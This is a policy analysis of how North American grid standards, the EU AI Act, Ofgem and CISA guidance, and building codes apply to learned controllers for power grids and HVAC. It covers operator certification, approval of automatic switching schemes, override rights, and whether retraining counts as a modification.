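As of December 2026, North America's grid standards, the EU's AI Act and Britain's energy rules do not yet require special approval for controllers that learn their behavior instead of following written rules. Older rules on control-room staff, automatic switching, fresh air and indoor temperatures apply to every controller, learned or not, and some of them do require approval. Official guidance on AI goes further, for example by recommending a human check on its actions, but ignoring guidance is not in itself an offence.

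### A certified person at the desk

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In the United States they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, which FERC approved in 2018, requires grid companies to staff every real-time operating position with a certified operator. For a transmission company, the certificate covers subjects including emergency operations, protection and voltage control. Someone without a certificate may carry out a reliability task only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. Under the standard, any failure to staff a position this way is a severe violation.

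The standard requires a certified person at the desk, and a learned policy cannot hold a certificate, so a company cannot replace everyone in its control room with one. But the operator does not have to approve each action. Protection equipment already trips lines automatically, and the standard would not stop a policy from switching lines in the same way. The certified operator would then be responsible for actions taken every few minutes, which they may not have had time to check.

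The drafters considered only human learners, and their view was that no trainee should be left in control of the grid (NERC, 2010). Their proposed footnote covered uncertified people "learning or observing" the work, while the current footnote covers anyone performing it.

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires each company to list its real-time reliability tasks and build operator training around them. If a learned policy took over line switching, the list would presumably include supervising it and taking back control. According to FERC, the official task force had already urged NERC, after the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, to have operators trained to recognize and respond to abnormal behavior in automatic systems.

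China's 1993 regulations on grid dispatch similarly require duty staff to pass an examination and hold a certificate. In September 2025, the country's energy authorities published a plan that promotes AI in dispatch, but it is an industrial policy, not an approval procedure.

### A legal duty to prepare for the next failure

Another NERC standard, TOP-001, requires a transmission company to make sure someone assesses the grid at least every 30 minutes. The assessment covers present conditions and those that would follow a possible failure. If it shows that the grid exceeds a limit, the company must start a plan to correct the problem. If the limit guards against cascading blackouts, the company has at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within that limit.

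N-1 security is part of an operator's legal duties. A policy that waits to act until a line is 99% loaded could leave a real operator with a predicted overload it must correct.

A policy that acts every five minutes can change the grid's layout six times between assessments made 30 minutes apart. A company would probably have to run the assessment more often, or check before each action that the grid could still withstand the next failure.

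NERC is also writing standards for "computational loads", which are data centres and cryptocurrency mines that consume very large amounts of electricity (Mali, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*). These standards don't address who or what operates the grid, so they are not rules on AI control. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is more relevant, but it imposes no requirements.

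### When automatic switching needs approval

The review of remedial action schemes is the closest thing to a licence for a grid controller. NERC's glossary defines them as schemes that detect predetermined grid conditions and automatically take corrective action, such as tripping a generator, cutting off load or reconfiguring the network.

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires the owner to send the details of a new or functionally modified scheme to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide region. According to FERC, the coordinator must complete its review before the scheme goes into service. A planning body then re-evaluates the scheme at least every five years to check that it still solves the problem it was designed for and does not interfere with other schemes or protection systems.

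There seems to be no published ruling on whether learned controllers count as such schemes. The glossary's wording suggests that only some do.

A topology policy that starts to act at 95% loading and splits substations by itself probably counts, because it detects a condition and reconfigures the network. Its owner could argue that it doesn't, since nobody predetermined the conditions to which a neural network responds, but a reviewer would see that as a reason for review.

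The glossary might exclude a voltage policy. It excludes controllers that remotely switch capacitors and reactors to regulate voltage where an operator would otherwise switch them by hand. It also excludes tap-changer controllers, but only if they are at the same station as the equipment and use only measurements taken there. That exclusion would not cover a policy that reads voltages across the whole network and moves 17 tap changers, like the one Shi and colleagues tested.

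Advisory tools fall outside the definition because it excludes automatic sequences that only an operator can start. This gives companies a strong practical reason to have an operator start each action. A tool that carries out a switching plan unasked probably needs review, but the same tool with the same weights needs none if it only proposes the plan.

### The EU's AI Act from December 2027

The AI Act is the only binding law covered here that regulates AI specifically. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

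The duties for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. For AI that is part of a regulated product, or a safety component of one, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The duties would therefore start in August 2028 for a learned safety control inside a gas boiler, but in December 2027 for one that protects a district heating network.

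It is uncertain how many learned controllers the Act will cover, because the 2024 text uses "safety component" narrowly in one part and more widely in another. The narrower meaning is in the recitals, which explain the law's purpose. They describe systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres. On this reading, a policy that sets the water temperature in a district heating network is not a safety component, because it is part of the network's normal operation, even though its mistakes could leave a town cold. A learned action filter that checks the policy's proposals would be a safety component.

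The Act's formal definition also includes any component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, which could cover the heating policy itself. The definition carries more legal weight than a recital, but courts use recitals to interpret definitions, and they have not yet had a case that required them to interpret this one.

A company that supplies a high-risk system will have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, build in automatic logging, and test its accuracy and robustness. For systems used in energy supply, the company assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to test the controller before it runs.

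Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust automatic output too much. The company that uses the system must assign this job to people with the training and authority to do it.

The article does not require a person to approve each action, so a controller could lawfully act alone every five minutes as long as someone could stop it. Stopping in a safe state will be much harder on a transmission grid than in a building, because a grid has no neutral state.

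### Guidance from Ofgem

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published the second edition of *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* on 13 May 2026. The guidance sets out good practice but creates no new duties. It gives reinforcement learning as an example of a technology that companies cannot fully test or explain. It therefore puts more weight on the system around the AI than on the AI component.

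For AI that controls physical equipment such as battery storage, Ofgem recommends a risk assessment, separate protection that keeps the equipment in a safe state, and training so that operators can recognize a malfunction and intervene. It warns that a malfunction in an opaque system can look exactly like normal operation. It also advises companies to compare AI with conventional technology before choosing it. The comparison would be more informative if the conventional controller were well tuned, and several of the building studies lacked such a comparison.

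The licence conditions behind the guidance are binding. If a company's AI causes it to break one, Ofgem does not accept the use of AI as an excuse or a reason for leniency, and can fine the company up to 10% of its turnover. The company cannot pass this responsibility to its software supplier.

Ofgem calls its approach outcomes-focused. That works better for harms that show up quickly, such as unfair treatment of customers, than for rare failures such as blackouts. Britain's security and quality of supply standard covers part of this gap by requiring the grid to withstand specified faults, and transmission licences make it binding.

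These arrangements may change. *AI deployment in electricity networks*, Yu's independent review for the government published in September 2026, recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy. In *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*, McCluskey promised an AI in Energy Strategy for the following year.

### Guidance from the cyber security agencies

The most direct official advice on letting AI act alone comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote it with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.

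CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI does change the control logic, owners should use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to signal when a person should step in. CISA advises testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then on the live plant. Owners should also set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI.

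The document lets the owner set those thresholds, so even the lenient 60% violation rate in Ali and colleagues' hotel controller would formally meet its advice.

CISA recommends designs in which the plant pushes its data out and nothing outside has permanent access back in. This is awkward for controllers that run in the cloud, such as Google's, because they need a path into the plant to send settings. An owner can avoid the problem by running the trained policy on a computer at the site. Otherwise the owner has to control the incoming path closely and check every setting locally, as Google did.

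CISA also notes that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that critical infrastructure requires. An owner who wants to follow a recognized standard for a learned controller therefore has few options.

### Fresh air, temperature and equipment

Building rules apply to the result and mostly don't cover how the controller reached it. Designers can use them to replace some of the vague requirements in a reward with numbers.

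ASHRAE's Standard 62.1 sets minimum ventilation rates. It becomes binding where a building code adopts it. The basic formula is

outdoor air = Rp × people + Ra × floor area.

For an office, Rp is 2.5 litres per second for each person and Ra is 0.3 litres per second for each square metre. An office of 1,000 square metres with 50 people therefore needs 125 + 300 = 425 litres per second, before corrections for how well the air mixes. With 25 people it still needs 362.5, because furniture and materials also pollute the air. A policy that saves energy by matching ventilation to the number of occupants can therefore cut airflow by only about 15% when half the people leave, if it is to meet the requirement.

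Comfort standards are usually less binding. An owner has to meet ASHRAE's Standard 55, for example, only if a code, a lease or a contract requires it. The standard gives the conditions that should satisfy most people. It also limits drift in temperatures that occupants do not control to 1.1 °C in 15 minutes and 2.2 °C in an hour. Kelvin-hours do not capture this limit, because a fast swing inside the comfort band adds nothing to the total.

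Minimum-temperature laws are stricter. From October to May, New York City landlords must heat homes to at least 68 °F (20 °C) between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. whenever it is below 55 °F (13 °C) outside, and to at least 62 °F (16.7 °C) at night. The learned controller in the Indiana house had a minimum of 17 °C at all hours. In a rented New York apartment, that minimum would be legal at night but 3 °C too low on a cold day. The designer would have to replace it with a limit that depends on the time of day and the outdoor temperature. A weighted penalty would not be enough, because a landlord cannot legally make up for a cold afternoon with a warm evening.

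Rules on heat at work are less common. California requires employers to provide water and cool rest areas once an occupied indoor workplace reaches 82 °F (27.8 °C). At 87 °F (30.6 °C), they must also cool the room or otherwise reduce exposure where feasible, among other duties. The rules don't forbid hot rooms, but because of these duties, a policy that lets an office warm up to save money can create costs that its reward leaves out.

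IEC 60730, an international safety standard for automatic controls, classifies software by its role in safety. Class A software performs functions on which safety does not rely. Class B software prevents an appliance from becoming unsafe, for example by cutting the power when it overheats, and class C software prevents special hazards such as an explosion in a burner. The simplest arrangement keeps the learned policy in class A, where it may change setpoints, and leaves the safety cut-outs to separate, conventional controls. This protects against fire and burst pipes, but does not prevent the policy from starting a compressor so often that it wears out early.

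### A legal right to override

Some rules let people overrule a demand-response controller. California's energy code specifies a thermostat that responds to grid signals but lets the occupant change the setting during a demand-response event. In larger buildings with digital controls in each zone, the code requires the system to be able to raise cooling setpoints by 4 °F (2.2 °C) on request. The facility's operators must be able to disable that response and adjust the setpoints themselves.

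A policy may raise the temperature, but it may not prevent people from lowering it. The code does not require the policy to respond sensibly after an override.

Britain's rules for home car chargers, in force since 2022, aim to protect the grid as well as the owner. New chargers must come with default charging hours outside peak demand, which the owner can change. They must also delay each start or change in charging by a random time, normally up to ten minutes. The owner can cancel this delay for a given charge.

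The delay keeps thousands of cars from starting to charge in the same second, which could disturb the grid's frequency, but it does not prevent a new local peak. If 50 cars on one street all choose 3 a.m. and each needs an hour of charging, random delays of up to ten minutes still leave all 50 charging between 3:10 and 4 a.m. The peak on the street's transformer is then as high as it would be without the delays. The Energy Act 2023 lets ministers set rules for other smart appliances, including heat pumps and batteries.

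### Switching on: a grid company and an office owner

The table shows what regulators would likely require in December 2026 of a US transmission company that wants a topology policy to switch lines without human approval, and of a California office owner who wants a policy to run the air conditioning. The entries for the transmission company assume that its policy counts as a remedial action scheme.

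| | Transmission company | Office owner |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before switching on | From the reliability coordinator | None specific to the policy; the usual tests for new controls |
| Main limits | Line and voltage limits, now and after the next failure | Minimum outdoor air; duties to staff in a hot office |
| Staff | A certified operator at the desk | No one has to be present |
| Taking back control | The company must be able to follow the coordinator's instructions | Operators must be able to disable the demand-response function |
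| After retraining | Probably a new review | No approval |

The company would have to explain to the coordinator when the policy acts, what it can do, and what happens if it fails or acts when it should not. The company can describe limits such as the loading at which the policy may start to act, the list of permitted actions, and the filter that checks each action, even though it cannot explain the policy's tens of thousands of weights one by one.

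A short list of actions makes this much easier. Some of the policies that Marchesini and colleagues trained chose from 50 actions. On a grid with 186 lines, checking every action against the loss of every line takes 50 × 186 = 9,300 calculations for one set of grid conditions. With 70,000 possible actions, it takes about 13 million. The company would have to repeat this for many combinations of demand, generation and maintenance, so a thorough review may be practical only with the shorter list.

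Even then, the review would show only that no single permitted action is disastrous in the conditions tested. A sequence of individually harmless actions can still leave the grid in a bad state. The company would also want a long record of the policy's advice while operators made the decisions, including every case in which they rejected the advice and why. The standards do not require such a record, but a cautious coordinator could well ask for one.

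The company must also follow NERC's cyber security standards, which cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. That clearly includes a computer that switches lines every five minutes. A tool that only suggests plans for the next day might not be covered.

The office owner has to prove far less in advance. California's code requires tests of certain ventilation and demand-response controls when a contractor installs them. These tests would show whether the dampers deliver the required air and whether the system responds to a signal, but not how the policy behaves in a heatwave. No one has to approve the reward, check how much weight it gives to comfort, or check whether a corner office gets too cold.

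A careful owner would still collect evidence, and the most useful would be measured outdoor airflow at the lowest damper position the policy can reach, temperatures for each room instead of an average, a count of compressor starts, and a test in which someone disconnects the policy on a hot afternoon. These records would also show whether the building had met its legal limits if a tenant complained or an inspector visited. Without them, the owner might have to rely on the supplier's figures for energy saved.

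### Does retraining count as a change?

What counts as a modification depends on the rule, and for grids the definition could determine whether a policy may keep learning at all. An apparent draft of NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* defines a functional modification as any change other than replacing components in a way that preserves the original function. The final standard lists more specific changes, including changes to a scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors.

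On a cautious reading, retraining requires a new review because it changes the logic: the new weights can produce different actions in the same conditions. A company might fairly describe retraining as correcting errors if it fixed one known fault and showed that the policy's behavior was otherwise unchanged, but retraining a neural network seldom changes only one behavior.

The standard gives the coordinator up to four months for a review, unless the two sides agree on another schedule. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks in their chiller-plant controller every day. A grid policy retrained that often would go through about 120 versions before the review of the first was due.

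The practical choice is to freeze the policy after approval and retrain it rarely. A company could instead ask the coordinator to approve the list of actions and the filter, leaving the company free to retrain the policy often within those limits. Reviewers would then have to assume that the policy might propose the worst permitted action at any time. No one has tested whether a coordinator would accept this.

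NERC's standard for configuration changes, CIP-010-4, may not cover retraining. It requires companies to record which software runs on their important control computers and to authorize changes to it. If a company treats a controller's weights as data, retraining can change the controller's behavior without changing any recorded version number. A company can prevent this by recording the weights file as software.

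Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system will require a new assessment. Changes that the supplier described in the original assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning in use. A supplier could therefore plan for monthly retraining on new weather and demand data, with fixed tests that each version must pass. Changing the reward, or giving the policy control of new equipment, would probably fall outside such a plan. Because the supplier assesses its own system, the protection this provides depends largely on how strict the supplier makes the tests.

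Ofgem recommends change control but does not define which changes matter. Offices may have no rule, so the policy that runs a building in August can differ from the one that passed its tests in May, and no one has to tell the tenants or the owner. An owner can require by contract that the supplier announce each new version, repeat the ventilation and temperature tests, and keep the previous weights ready to restore. The same clause should cover changes to prices, sensors and equipment, because these can make a policy behave badly even if its weights stay the same.
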